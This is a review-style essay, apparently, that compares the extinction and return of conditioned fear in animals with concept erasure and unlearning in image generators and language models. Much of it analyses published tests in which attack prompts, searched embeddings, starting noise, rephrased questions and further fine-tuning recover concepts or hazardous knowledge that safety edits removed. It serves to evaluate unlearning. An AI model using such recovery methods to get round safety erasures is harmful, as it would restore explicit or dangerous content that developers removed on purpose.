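A linear unit, the simplest component of a neural network, also adds up weighted inputs. Training by gradient descent moves each weight a small step against the slope of the loss. If the loss is half the squared error, its slope is

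$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_i}\,\tfrac{1}{2}(y - \hat y)^2 = -(y - \hat y)\,x_i$$

Multiplying this by $-\lambda$ gives $\lambda x_i (y - \hat y)$, which is the Rescorla-Wagner rule. Engineers know it as the delta rule, which Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published in 1960. Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, credits Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto with noticing in 1981 that the two rules are the same.

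The match is exact only for a single linear unit. In a deep network, the update to each weight also depends on the other layers, so the examples below illustrate what can happen but not to what extent.

### When extinction deletes and when it inhibits

Suppose a cue has a weight of 1 and the learning rate is 0.2. If the cue appears alone and without a shock, the error is 0 − 1 = −1, and the weight falls to 0.8. The next trial lowers it to 0.64, and further trials take it towards 0. In this model, a cue with a weight of 0 is no different from one the animal has never met, so extinction deletes the learned association.

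Now suppose that extinction takes place in a new context, which starts with a weight of 0 and has the same learning rate. Cue and context are both present, so both receive the same correction:

| Trials without a shock | Cue extinguished alone | Cue extinguished in the new context | Weight of the context | Response in that context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
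| 2 | 0.64 | 0.68 | −0.32 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.54 | −0.46 | 0.08 |
| Very many | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |

The difference between the two weights stays at 1 while their sum approaches 0, so the weights approach 0.5 and −0.5. The response disappears, but removing the context, which acts as the inhibitor, brings back half of it, an effect called renewal.

Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022), in *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, found that the Rescorla-Wagner model treats extinction as pure unlearning only if the modeller leaves out the context. Critics of the model often assume that it always does.

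The even split comes from the equal learning rates. If the context learned three times as fast as the cue, the cue's weight would fall only to 0.75. One version of the model by Paskewitz and colleagues gives unfamiliar features a higher learning rate, so a new box would take more than half of the correction. Dividing the context into several features also preserves more of the cue's weight. If there were nine features, all learning at the cue's rate, the cue would end at 0.9.

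Training on other cues as well can bring the result closer to deletion. Suppose that the same context also appears with a second cue whose response must stay at 1, like an example in a retain set. A strongly inhibitory context would reduce that response. If training alternates between the two cues in small steps until both responses are right, the first cue ends at 1/3, the context at −1/3 and the second cue at 4/3. With eight such cues instead of one, the first cue would end at 0.1.

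Error-driven learning can therefore either delete an association or inhibit it, depending on which other weights can change to correct the error. This may help explain why, in Samanta and colleagues' small network, restoring the bias recovered the suppressed signal only when the first layer was held fixed.

In animals, the box where extinction took place doesn't always reduce fear of every cue, as a context with a negative weight should. Paskewitz and colleagues can account for this by adding a feature that is active only when a particular cue and a particular context occur together. A negative weight on that feature suppresses fear of that cue in that context without affecting other cues. This brings the model closer to Bouton's view that the context determines which of two meanings the cue has.

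### Extinction inside linear transformers

Qiao tested the rule in linear transformers, relatives of the networks behind most language models. As such a model reads a sequence, each attention layer keeps a table of numbers, $S$, that links cues to outcomes. In a type called DeltaNet, each new item changes the table as follows:

$$S \leftarrow S + \beta\, k^T (v - kS)$$

Here $k$ is the row of numbers that represents the cue, $v$ is the row for the outcome and $\beta$ is the learning rate. This is the Rescorla-Wagner rule applied to several outcome numbers at once. The older Hebbian rule adds $k^T v$ without subtracting the prediction. Under both rules, the table changes as the model reads, while the trained weights stay fixed. The experiments therefore test memory for the current input, whereas concept erasure changes the weights.

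In calculations with artificial cues, presenting a cue without its outcome removed 97% of the response under the delta rule. It removed none under the Hebbian rule, because an outcome of zero adds nothing to the table under that rule. Trained one-layer models lost 96% of the response with the delta rule and 0% with the Hebbian rule, though Qiao had trained them only to recall arbitrary pairs, not on extinction.

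Qiao tested for spontaneous recovery by letting the models read other items after extinction and then presenting the cue again. Qiao proved that the response of a single table can't recover if the other items share no features with the cue. The proof doesn't cover models with several layers, and the response in two-layer DeltaNet models at first seemed to recover by 8.11% of its original size.

This recovery disappeared once Qiao added two controls. The first tested a cue the model had never seen, because the models tend to predict any outcome in the current sequence, whatever the cue. The second kept the tests within the sequence lengths used in training, because training had never adjusted the numbers that mark later positions. Across 20 settings and 60 models, the largest average rise in any setting with both controls was 0.29%.

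The difference between the responses to the two cues could be misleading on its own. In one setting it grew by 26.5% of the original response, but only because the response to the new control cue had fallen sharply.

Relearning also suggested that extinction under the delta rule had deleted the association. After extinction, one new pairing produced a response 1.06 times as large as one pairing produced for a fresh cue. Under the Hebbian rule, where extinction had removed none of the association, the ratio was 11.04.

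These models had at most two layers, and the cue appeared without a separate context that could have absorbed part of the correction. The results therefore match the calculation in which the cue appears alone. They don't show whether a response would recover in a model that could store the correction elsewhere.

### What a head start in relearning means

Vafidis and Rangel (2024), in *Stimulus-to-stimulus learning in RNNs with cortical inductive biases*, did find faster relearning in a recurrent network, one whose units feed back into each other. They modelled the units on cells in the brain's cortex and trained the network to predict an outcome from a cue, then presented the cue alone until the prediction had almost vanished. The network relearned the same outcome faster than it learned a new one, because the units' response to the cue had not fallen to zero.

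Yet in their discussion Vafidis and Rangel describe the mechanism as unlearning, which erases earlier learning and so does not allow faster reacquisition. The most likely way to reconcile this with their result is that the unlearning was incomplete, and that longer extinction would have removed the head start. The comparison is also imperfect, because what remained of the old response may have slowed learning of the new outcome as well as sped up relearning of the old one. Separating the two effects would require a network that had never learned the first pair.

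Relearning can even restore material that the retraining leaves out. Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, trained a network on 100 random associations, damaged them by training it on 5 new ones, and then retrained it on only some of the original 100. Early in retraining, the omitted associations improved almost as much as the retrained ones, even when only 10 were retrained. Because the associations were random, those 10 couldn't have taught the network the other 90, so it must still have held information about them.

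This happens because each association depends on many weights, and each weight serves many associations. Retraining on a few associations pushes the weights back towards their old values, which helps the rest. Hinton and Plaut calculated the size of this effect for a simpler network with no middle layer and inputs of 0 or 1. On average, retraining one association improves another by a quarter as much as retraining that one directly would. If 50 are retrained and the direct gain is 1 unit, each retrained association gains 1 + 49 × 0.25 = 13.25 units, and each of the rest gains 50 × 0.25 = 12.5. The rest therefore improve 94% as fast at first. The effect fades as retraining continues, and it is much weaker between individual associations in a large network whose inputs average zero.

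Training on unrelated material can also improve a network's recall of what it has lost. Harvey and Stone (1995), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, used a network of the same size and also damaged 100 associations by training on 5 new ones. They then trained it on 5 more, unrelated to either set. Performance on the original 100 improved after the first pass through the unrelated material in 63.4% of 380 runs, but after the fifth pass fewer than half the runs were still better than before this training. When they damaged the network with random noise instead, 65.3% of runs improved after the first pass, and more than half remained better for all 50 passes.

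Geometry explains why. Suppose the damage has moved the weights 3 units from their original position, and the new task pulls them towards a point 4 units from that position in a perpendicular direction. A tenth of the way there, the damage has shrunk to 2.7 units and the sideways movement is 0.4, so the weights are $\sqrt{2.7^2 + 0.4^2} \approx 2.73$ units from their original position. They have moved closer to it, although the new task contains nothing about the old one. By the end they are 4 units away, further than the damage had moved them. In a network with many weights, two unrelated directions are usually close to perpendicular, so this should happen often. The real effect was weaker than the geometry predicts, and the percentages count improvements without measuring their size.

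Concept resurgence resembles this result because the erased concept also returns after training on other material. It could therefore happen in a model with no inhibitor, if erasure moved the weights only a short way. The return would still be evidence that information had survived, but not that part of the model was actively suppressing it.

Whether relearning helps also depends on how the forgetting happened. *Free-Lunch Learning* proves that, in networks that spread each association over many weights, relearning some associations becomes more likely to restore others as the number of weights grows. But *Falling towards Forgetfulness* (Stone and Jupp, 2008) proves that relearning some associations tends to harm the rest if forgetting has shrunk all the weights towards zero. The second proof covers linear networks, and 100 simulations with 50 relearned and 50 neglected associations agreed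 with it.

This result limits what we can conclude from a failed relearning test. If every weight in a linear network has halved, doubling them all restores every association exactly, so no information was lost. But someone who retrained half of the associations and saw the others get worse might conclude that erasure had deleted them.

### Matching the animal tests to tests of models

Most tests of extinguished fear have a rough counterpart for erased models:

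| Animal test | Nearest counterpart in a model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal: change the box | Change the prompt, the surrounding text or the starting image | Testing leaves the weights unchanged |
| Spontaneous recovery: wait | Train further on unrelated material | Waiting by itself has no effect |
| Reinstatement: give the shock alone | Show the model the concept without its name | If the model trains on it, it may learn the concept afresh |
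| Rapid reacquisition: pair tone and shock again | Relearning test | A never-trained model can serve as the comparison |
| Silencing the extinction cells | Weaken or reverse part of the edit | The tester can see exactly which weights changed |
| Reminder followed by a drug or extinction | No established counterpart | Running a prompt doesn't make weights changeable |

Spontaneous recovery is the poorest match. A model with frozen weights gives the same answer next year as today, provided the prompt and the random numbers are the same. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, too, responses don't change with time alone, so Paskewitz and colleagues made negative weights decay. If the context's weight of −0.5 loses a tenth of its size each week, it shrinks to −0.24 after seven weeks, and the response in the extinction box rises from 0 to 0.26. In *ConFER* (2024), another model of extinction, the link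 between the context and the extinction memory weakens over 21 simulated days until fear fully returns.

Decay of this kind doesn't fit every result. Animals recover more fear when they leave the box and also wait than when they only leave it. In the two-weight example, leaving the box removes all of the inhibition, so waiting as well should bring back no more fear. A model could match the animal result only if some of the inhibition belonged to features that both boxes share.

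Artificial networks can have weights that fade, though widely used image generators and language models don't. Hinton and Plaut gave each connection a slow weight for lasting knowledge and a fast weight that shrank by 1% after every update. Retraining on a few old associations let the fast weights cancel the damage from newer learning, but the newer associations came back as the fast weights faded. An erasure stored only in such fast weights would presumably wear off too.

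Models have an advantage over animals as test subjects because researchers can copy them exactly. Testing an animal can change it, as the brief visits to the box did in Haubrich and colleagues' experiments, but every test of a model can start from the same erased copy. Researchers can also compare that copy with the unedited original. In rats, the erased and unerased memories belong to different individuals, so experimenters have to compare group averages.

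The other advantage of artificial networks is that a developer who can afford it can train two models on the same data, except that one model's data leaves out the concept, and use that model as the control. Rats that have never been shocked are a reasonable control, but they differ from the treated rats in many small ways.

The erasing procedures also differ. An experimenter extinguishes fear by playing the tone without the shock, which amounts to training towards an outcome of 0. Erased Stable Diffusion trains past 0, towards the opposite of the prompt's original effect. Following the tone with something pleasant would be a closer match in animals.

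### How unlearning research uses the comparison

Researchers who study unlearning borrow from the science of memory, but their results rarely depend on it. In *Where Do Erased Concepts Go in Diffusion Models?*, a workshop paper on avoidance and destruction, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues cite experiments by Zhang, Kim and Tonegawa on the brain's fear and reward cells. They hypothesise that diffusion models similarly redirect an erased concept elsewhere. The comparison takes up one paragraph of the introduction, and their experiments would mean the same without it. They also describe Zhang, Kim and Tonegawa's findings as suggesting a biological mechanism for erasing memories, although switching off the extinction cells in those experiments brought the fear back.

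*Memory Self-Regeneration* (Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues, 2025) instead borrows the distinction between short-term and long-term memory. It calls forgetting short-term when an image generator recovers an erased concept quickly, and long-term when recovery is slow. These labels describe the speed of recovery in the test and don't imply that the model has two memory systems like those in people.

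Biology has influenced the design of some methods. *Learn to Forget* (2020) draws on active forgetting, a theory in which certain brain cells release dopamine to break down a memory. In place of those cells, it uses a small generator to produce adjustments that weaken what a model has memorised. *Hypnopaedia-Aware Machine Unlearning via Psychometrics of Artificial Mental Imagery* (2024) makes a looser comparison with motivated forgetting, in which people push away unwanted memories.

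*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (Xu and Strohmer, 2025) cites reconsolidation studies, in which extinction follows a reminder, and studies of people deliberately suppressing memories as intuitive and empirical support for a method that blurs some information while reinforcing the rest. The method's objective balances the usefulness of the model's output against how much it reveals about the data to be forgotten. It includes no reminder and no period in which a memory is open to change, so the mathematical results neither depend on reconsolidation nor test it. The human evidence is also weaker than Xu and Strohmer suggest, given the failed replication by Chalkia and colleagues.

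No unlearning study appears to have tested a true analogue of reconsolidation. Gradient descent does share one feature with it. Training has to activate an association to change it directly, because the weights from an input don't change on a trial where that input is absent. But the activation and the change happen in the same step. Training can change a model's weights at any time, and prompting the model an hour earlier makes no difference.

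A real analogue of reconsolidation would need weights that are normally hard to change but become easier to change for a limited time after the model retrieves the concept. The test would follow Nader's experiment with anisomycin. One copy of the model would get a reminder and then the erasing update, a second would get the update without a reminder, and a third would get the reminder but not the update until the period had ended. If only the first copy lost the concept, the reminder would have made the stored information changeable. Relearning tests comparing that copy with a model never trained on the concept would still be needed to show whether any of the information was left.

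## Recovery when the prompt, the image or the sampling changes

A test for something like renewal changes an erased model's input or sampling procedure, but not its weights. If the concept then appears, new training cannot have restored it, though the input may have supplied part of it. This is hardly a concern with a translated prompt, but it is a serious one with a half-finished picture of the erased concept.

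### Prompts in other languages

A translated prompt asks for the same picture in different words, so it supplies nothing extra. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2025) scored an unerased image generator and several erased versions on how much explicit content they produced. It used ordinary prompts, prompts in other languages and attack prompts, which are meant to get round the erasure:

| Model | Ordinary prompts | Other languages | Attack prompts |
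|---|---|---|---|
| Unerased | 0.647 | 0.324 | 0.801 |
| UCE | 0.604 | 0.252 | 0.776 |
| ESD | 0.344 | 0.159 | 0.479 |

The unerased model's score halves in other languages, presumably because it follows them less well, so the similar drop in ESD's score doesn't mean that the erasure works twice as well there. ESD produces 53% as much explicit content as the unerased model under ordinary prompts, 49% in other languages and 60% under attack prompts. Attack prompts therefore recover a little of the erased content, and translation recovers none. UCE had hardly erased anything here, so there was little to recover.

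In the top row, the attack prompts raise the score of a model from which nothing was erased. Without that row, a reader could mistake the prompts' general effectiveness for a return of erased material.

### Searching for an input that works

Lu and colleagues ran the same tests on seven erasure methods, using Stable Diffusion 1.4. They erased ten objects, including churches, golf balls and tench (a fish), as well as the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. The methods were ESD-x, ESD-u, UCE, gradient ascent, task vectors, STEREO and RECE. RECE calculates its edit directly, as UCE does, then searches for embeddings that still produce the concept and edits again.

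Two of the tests search for an input. Textual inversion starts from pictures of the concept, 100 of them in this case, and adjusts an embedding until the erased model produces similar pictures from it. The embedding need not correspond to any word. The other search, UnlearnDiffAtk, looks for a prompt instead. Three further tests, explained below, supply an unfinished picture or extra noise. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased object:

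| Method | Concept's name | Searched embedding | Searched prompt | Picture begun for 5 steps | Picture begun for 10 steps | Extra noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 13.0 |
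| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 |
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 |

The classifier recognised the object in only 78% of the unedited model's own pictures, so full recovery would be about 78%. UCE comes close to that with an embedding found by search. The percentages cover the ten objects. For the three styles, Lu and colleagues used CLIP similarity, which scores how well a picture matches a description.

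Methods that look much alike when the prompt names the erased concept give different results with the searched embedding, and the difference largely depends on which weights they changed. UCE, ESD-x and RECE, which edit only the cross-attention layers, all score above 58%. ESD-u, task vectors and gradient ascent, which change other parts of the network, range from 32% down to 0.6%.

The most resistant methods also have the worst side effects. Accuracy on unrelated concepts is about 52% for gradient ascent and 53% for STEREO, compared with 75% for UCE. But general damage can't fully explain their resistance, because losing a third of general accuracy wouldn't reduce 71% to 0.6%.

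The 0.6% for gradient ascent is somewhat suspect for another reason. After the search, the model's pictures matched the concept less well than when the model was given the concept's name (a CLIP similarity of 22.7 against 24.3), so the search evidently missed at least one better input. The search for a prompt did better, with 6.5%. The first failure therefore reflects the search as much as the model.

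RECE's ranking depends heavily on the test. It ranks near STEREO, at 7.2%, under the prompt search alone, but near ESD-x under the embedding search.

### What a searched embedding can carry

Textual inversion was designed for personalisation, not for testing whether a model has forgotten something. People use it to make an image generator draw something it has no word for, such as their own dog. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) includes the learned embeddings in its tests because ordinary users rely on them. But if the technique can introduce a dog the model has never seen, it may also be able to reintroduce churches to a model from which they were deleted.

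In the earlier UCE example, the matrix row after the edit was (2, 2, 4.9), so the embedding for "Van Gogh", (1, 0, 0), gave an output of 2 instead of 5. But a search can try embeddings other than the name's. For example, (2.5, 0, 0) gives 2.5 × 2 = 5, which the later layers turn into Van Gogh's style as they did before the edit.

A search could reach 5 with almost any row of numbers, including one from a model never trained on a Van Gogh. But in that model, a 5 would have no special effect on the later layers. So the recovery shows that the erased model's later layers still respond to the old signal. This is expected for UCE, which doesn't edit those layers.

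The example understates what the never-trained model could do. Such a model might well have learned the concepts of thick paint, night skies and the colour yellow, and a search could combine them into a fair imitation. Experiments would have to show how close it could get. In a real layer, an embedding must also get many outputs right at once, which leaves a search less freedom than matching one number does.

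The results for gradient ascent partly answer the objection. The same kind of search, with the same number of example pictures, did not bring back churches or golf balls in models erased this way. If an embedding could carry a whole concept into any working image generator, it should have done so here too. Recovery in UCE and ESD-x therefore depended on something in their weights, but the comparison doesn't show whether that was the concept itself or just undamaged layers that can assemble it from parts.

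Whether the search had access to the erased model also matters. *M-ErasureBench* found that when the search had full access, learned embeddings and searched starting noise could reproduce erased concepts more than 90% of the time. Without access, it found that learned embeddings reproduced most categories less than half the time, although random perturbations raised the rate substantially. For ESD and UCE, the perturbations raised it above 50% for birds, cats, deer and trucks. An embedding found without the erased model can't exploit that model's peculiarities, so recovering a concept with one is somewhat better evidence that an old route to the concept is still open.

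### Pictures with a hole, and pictures half finished

Lu and colleagues also gave the erased models images as input. In the inpainting test, they covered a square in the middle of a picture of the concept and had the model fill it in. They reasoned that a model with no knowledge of the concept should fail.

The classifier recognised the object in 62% to 69% of the completed pictures, depending on the method, against 78% for the unedited model. Those figures mean very little, because the classifier saw the whole picture and the square covered only 19% of it (225 pixels wide in a picture 512 pixels wide). The rest of the picture already showed a church before the erased model did anything. Classifying the pictures with the hole still empty would have shown how much the models contributed, but the published results don't include that comparison.

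Scores for the filled square alone are more useful. CLIP similarity inside the square was 29.5 for the unedited model, 26.9 for UCE, 25.9 for task vectors, 24.8 for gradient ascent and 22.7 for STEREO. Surprisingly, the task-vector model filled in recognisable pieces of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, although it had resisted the embedding search almost as well as STEREO. This may not show that it retained the style, since the visible part of the painting is full of swirls that a model never trained on Van Gogh might also continue. The scores are also hard to interpret, since gradient ascent scored 24.3 on ordinary prompts while producing almost no recognisable objects.

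Lu and colleagues ran a better test using partly generated images. They used the original model to start generating an image of the concept, stopped after 5 or 10 of the 50 steps, and used the model with the concept erased to finish it. After 5 steps the image is still mostly noise, but its layout has already begun to form.

UCE finished the object in 42.7% of cases after 5 steps and 62.1% after 10, while STEREO's rate rose from 3.2% to 21.2%. STEREO trains against a long list of searched embeddings and held up well against another searched embedding, but its training never included partly generated images. Its resistance to searched embeddings evidently didn't carry over completely to these images.

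The original model's first five or ten steps put something of the concept into the half-finished picture, but they aren't enough by themselves to produce a church. Every erased model received pictures begun in the same way, and the model erased by gradient ascent completed only 1.1% and 3.2% of them as churches. The erased model has to contribute the rest of the church, and a model erased with UCE can still do so.

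It would have helped to have the unedited model finish the same pictures with an empty prompt, to show how often it completes a church without being told to. UCE, in the version Lu and colleagues tested, makes the concept's name behave like an empty prompt. If the edited model completed churches at about the same rate, the edit would have cut only the link from the name to the concept.

### Extra noise

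In the noise test, Lu and colleagues used only the ordinary prompt and added extra random noise after each step, so that the unfinished picture varied more than usual. If an erased model merely steers away from the concept, this noise may push the picture back to where the concept is likely. In this test, ESD-x produced the object in 30.7% of cases, ESD-u in 27.7% and UCE in 21.9%. In some cases, the test produced a church where both searches had failed. Lu and colleagues treat such recoveries, which need no optimised input, as a sign that the models still encode the concept and only weakly steer away from it.

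The objection that the input supplies the concept has no force here, because random noise contains no churches. The trouble is the way the pictures were counted. For each prompt, the test produced 24 pictures with different noise settings and kept the one that CLIP rated most similar to the concept. Suppose that an erased model draws the object in 1% of its pictures, as ESD-u did under ordinary prompting, and that each picture is an independent try. The chance of at least one success in 24 is

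$$1 - 0.99^{24} \approx 0.21$$

which is not far below the 27.7% that Lu and colleagues found. For UCE, with 4.4% per picture, the same sum gives 66%, three times the rate they observed.

This calculation overstates how much repeated tries help, because the tries aren't independent. An erasure that fails probably fails repeatedly on the same few concepts, and CLIP won't always pick the right picture. Even so, repeated tries could account for much of the effect. A comparison with the best of 24 ordinary pictures is missing.

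The extra noise also looks less important when compared with standard samplers, the procedures that turn the network's predictions into a picture. Lu and colleagues ran two that add a moderate amount of fresh noise at each step. With those, UCE already reached about 17% to 18%, so the extra noise added only four or five points. For ESD-u the gain was larger, from about 13% to 27.7%.

They also sketch a proof that noise gives an erased concept some chance of appearing. The proof assumes that weak traces of the concept remain, so it isn't evidence that they do.

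The final version of the study adds a test that gives the erased model much more help. Lu and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise the concept in unfinished images, then used it to steer each step of the erased model's image generation towards the concept. An online summary of the final paper gives recovery rates of 45.6% for UCE, 30.2% for task vectors and 3.7% for gradient ascent. Combining the classifier with extra noise raised the rate for UCE to 75.6%, nearly that of the unedited model.

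The classifier clearly provides outside help here, because it learned the concept from examples and keeps correcting the image during generation. The high figures for UCE show that the erased model can be made to produce the concept, but they are weaker evidence that UCE left the concept in the model. The low figure for gradient ascent is more informative, since even constant correction hardly ever produced the object.

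### Starting noise that leads to a given picture

With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise and the prompt together determine the image. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2025) took an image of an erased concept, searched for starting noise from which the erased model would reproduce it, and checked whether that noise could plausibly have been drawn at random.

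Both parts matter. Reproducing a church from extremely strange noise would be of little interest, because no ordinary run would ever start there. To judge how strange the noise was, they compared pictures of the concept with everyday photographs that didn't show it, drawn from a collection called COCO:

$$d = \frac{\mathrm{EMD}(E, N)}{\mathrm{EMD}(R, N)}$$

The distributions $E$, $R$ and $N$ describe how improbable the noise is for pictures of the erased concept, for the reference photographs, and for genuinely random noise, respectively. EMD, the earth mover's distance, measures how much one distribution has to shift to match another. If $d$ is near 1, the erased concept is about as easy to reach as anything else. Successful erasure should make $d$ large, and it is 43 in the paper's illustration of success.

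They tested nine erasure methods and six concepts, and also ran the unerased model. The supplement to *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* gives the full results. In the table, quality is in decibels, where 10 more means a tenth of the squared error, and Rusanovsky and colleagues count 25 or above as high:

| Concept | $d$, unerased model | $d$, erased models | Quality, unerased model | Quality, erased models |
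|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 2.06 | 1.78–2.17 | 28.7 | 28.7–28.8 |
| Parachute | 2.17 | 1.77–2.43 | 32.5 | 32.3–32.5 |
| Garbage truck | 1.98 | 1.05–1.94 | 29.0 | 28.9–29.0 |
| Tench | 0.52 | 0.42–1.03 | 31.4 | 31.4 |
| Van Gogh | 1.76 | 1.18–1.77 | 27.6 | 27.2–27.6 |
| Nudity | 1.37 | 0.54–1.45 | 34.2 | 34.1–34.3 |

Erasure made almost no difference to the results in the table. Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that the methods did not truly erase the concepts. The results could also mean that the test doesn't measure knowledge of the concept, in which case a model trained without any images of churches would get the same numbers.

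The second explanation is plausible because the noise has room for the whole picture. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, it consists of 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers, exactly as many as the compressed picture that the network produces. A searched embedding is far smaller and can affect the picture only through the text layers, whereas the network forms the picture from the noise itself.

Their definitions also differ from those needed to judge deletion. They count a model as remembering an image if it can generate that image with reasonable likelihood, whether or not it learned to do so by training on it. By that definition, a model never trained on churches would count as remembering them if it could piece one together from walls and windows.

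The researchers also checked whether the method could reproduce any image at all. They cut a church picture into small squares, shuffled them, and searched for noise that would generate the shuffled picture. The result was poor, at about 15 decibels, which means its squared error was over twenty times that of an average intact church. So choosing the noise isn't enough to produce an arbitrary pattern. This control is useful but lenient, because shuffled squares look like nothing in the training data, while a church shares its stone, sky and straight lines with thousands of other things. The conclusion needs a test with a natural-looking picture of something the model never learned.

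*M-ErasureBench* tests recovery with almost no text. When the starting noise was found by searching on the erased model and the prompt was either empty or just the word "image", nearly every category came back more than half the time. Without access to the erased model, an empty prompt was still enough to bring back most categories. An empty prompt names nothing, so the picture has to come from the noise and the weights together, and the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

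The ratio $d$ also has a weakness, because it can hide an increase in both of the distances it compares. For EraseDiff, one of the nine methods, $d$ for nudity is 0.54, as if explicit pictures had become easier to reach than ordinary photographs. But EraseDiff made both harder to reach. According to the supplement to *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, explicit pictures are more than five times as far from random noise as in the unerased model, and the reference photographs are nearly fourteen times as far.

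Rusanovsky and colleagues found 1,000 clearly different starting points for a single picture of a garbage truck, in a model from which ESD had erased garbage trucks. They take this as a sign that complete erasure may be intractable. But the variety comes from the first step of their procedure, which finds different compressed versions of the same picture. That step uses the decoder, the part of the program that expands a compressed picture into pixels, and ESD doesn't change the decoder. The unerased model also showed about as much variety, so the 1,000 starting points reflect how Stable Diffusion works in general more than they reflect a surviving memory.

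### Rephrased questions in language models

For language models, the natural test is to ask for the same fact in another form. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested RMU and another unlearning method on WMDP and their own biology test. Simply rephrasing a question, or putting a few example questions and answers before it, could raise accuracy more than tenfold.

Only the part of this tenfold rise above 25% is evidence of surviving knowledge. WMDP offers four answers to each question, so guessing scores 25%. The score must have started at 10% or below, since it can't end above 100%, and a model that only lacked the knowledge would do better than that by picking at random. Part of the rise therefore probably reflects a model that has gone back to giving usable answers.

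Rephrasing the prompt is a cleaner test than adding example questions, because the examples can contain related facts. Multiple choice has a similar but milder flaw, because the options include the right answer and the model only has to recognise it.

In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested a model whose developers had tried to make it forget Harry Potter. The forgetting held up well on the developers' own measure, which scores how familiar the model seems with the books when it continues a text. But when asked questions about the books, it did about as well as the original model.

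### The controls that are missing

The best way to check whether the input supplies the concept would be to repeat the test on a model that was never trained on that concept. Blank Canvas Diffusion is close to such a model for Van Gogh, and someone could keep its weights fixed and search for an embedding that makes it paint in his style. It has imitated artists with a trained add-on for each one, but that doesn't show whether an embedding would be enough, because an add-on can hold far more information about a style. If the search succeeded about as often as it does after ESD-x, recovering Van Gogh's style after ESD-x would be little evidence that the erased model still contained it.

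Neither Lu and colleagues nor Rusanovsky and colleagues included a model that was never trained on the erased concept. Their unedited model shows what full recovery looks like, but interpreting a recovery rate of 66% or 71% also requires the rate for a model that never learned the concept, which may be well above zero.

To save compute, the tester can skip the retraining and instead run the same search for something that can't have been in the model's training data, such as a product designed after the data were collected. The success rate of that search serves as the baseline. The product should be about as complicated as the erased object, or the comparison won't be fair.

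Failed searches also need a control. The 0.6% for gradient ascent suggests that the churches are gone only if the same search can find something the damaged model can still draw. If the model draws golf balls when asked but the search can't find an embedding for them, then the search's failure with churches isn't evidence that they were deleted.

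## Recovery after further training in image generators

In a relearning test, researchers train a model a little further after a concept has been erased and check whether the concept comes back. If the new training includes pictures of the concept, the model may simply learn it from them, as Blank Canvas Diffusion learned to imitate painters.

Researchers can distinguish recovery from new learning in two ways. They can train the erased model and a model never trained on the concept on the same pictures of it. If the erased model learns the concept faster, it had a head start, as in the rapid reacquisition of an extinguished fear. They can also train the erased model only on pictures without the concept. If the concept still returns, the model can't have learned it from those pictures.

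### Speed compared with a never-trained model

*Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) shows that a relearning test can be misleading without a comparison model that was never trained on the erased material. It tested image classifiers that had lost one of ten classes. Among those that had lost the class through ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on that class rose from 0% to an average of 32% in the relearning test. Classifiers retrained without the class reached 33%, so the rise to 32% is not evidence that knowledge of the class had survived.

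Mandal and Gottwald ran what may be the only comparison of this kind on image generators, described in Mandal and Gottwald (2025), *UNO*. They used variational autoencoders, small networks that turn a list of random numbers into a picture. They erased the digit 1 from a generator of handwritten digits and male faces from a generator of celebrity portraits. They then trained each erased model on 20 examples of what it had lost, did the same with a model that had never seen any, and calculated

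$$R = \frac{|p^{(50)} - p^{(0)}|}{|p_r^{(50)} - p_r^{(0)}|}$$

where $p^{(t)}$ is the share of the erased model's pictures that show the erased class after $t$ training updates, and $p_r^{(t)}$ is the same share for the never-trained model. If the erased model goes from 0% to 30% while the never-trained one goes from 0% to 20%, $R$ is 1.5. Deletion predicts a ratio of about 1.

For faces, four erasure methods gave ratios between 1.33 and 1.53, so the erased models did have a head start. This evidence is weaker than four independent results would be, because each figure comes from a single run and all four have the same denominator, which comes from one run of the never-trained model. If that model happened to learn slowly, all four ratios would be too high.

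For the digit, five methods gave ratios between 0.26 and 0.32, and gradient ascent gave 0. Mandal and Gottwald take this as a sign that the models had unlearned the digit. But a model that has merely lost a concept should learn it as fast as a model that never had it, not three times more slowly. Something must have interfered with the new training, and such interference could also hide surviving information. For gradient ascent, the cause is obvious, because the method had ruined the model's pictures of every digit.

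### Return without pictures of the concept

Suriyakumar and colleagues, whose experiment with Jennifer Aniston introduced concept resurgence, tested seven erasure methods on four tasks. The methods were ESD, UCE, MACE, SDD, EraseDiff, SalUn and ScissorHands. SDD trains the model to treat the concept's name as if there were no prompt, and EraseDiff has a similar aim but uses a different optimisation. SalUn and ScissorHands first identify the weights that matter most to the concept, then retrain those.

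The tasks were to erase 100 celebrities, the film character Iron Man, three kinds of object (cars, ships and birds), and unsafe content such as violence and self-harm. After the erasure, each model trained for 1,000 steps on other material from the same domain: 250 generated pictures of ten other famous people for the celebrities, pictures of things like trout, bees and roses for the objects, and pictures from harmless prompts for unsafe content.

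The table gives the scores for Stable Diffusion 1.4 before and after this training. A score of 1 means an automatic detector found the erased concept in every picture.

| Method | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.144 → 0.950 | 0.000 → 0.100 | 0.192 → 0.990 | 0.547 → 0.840 |
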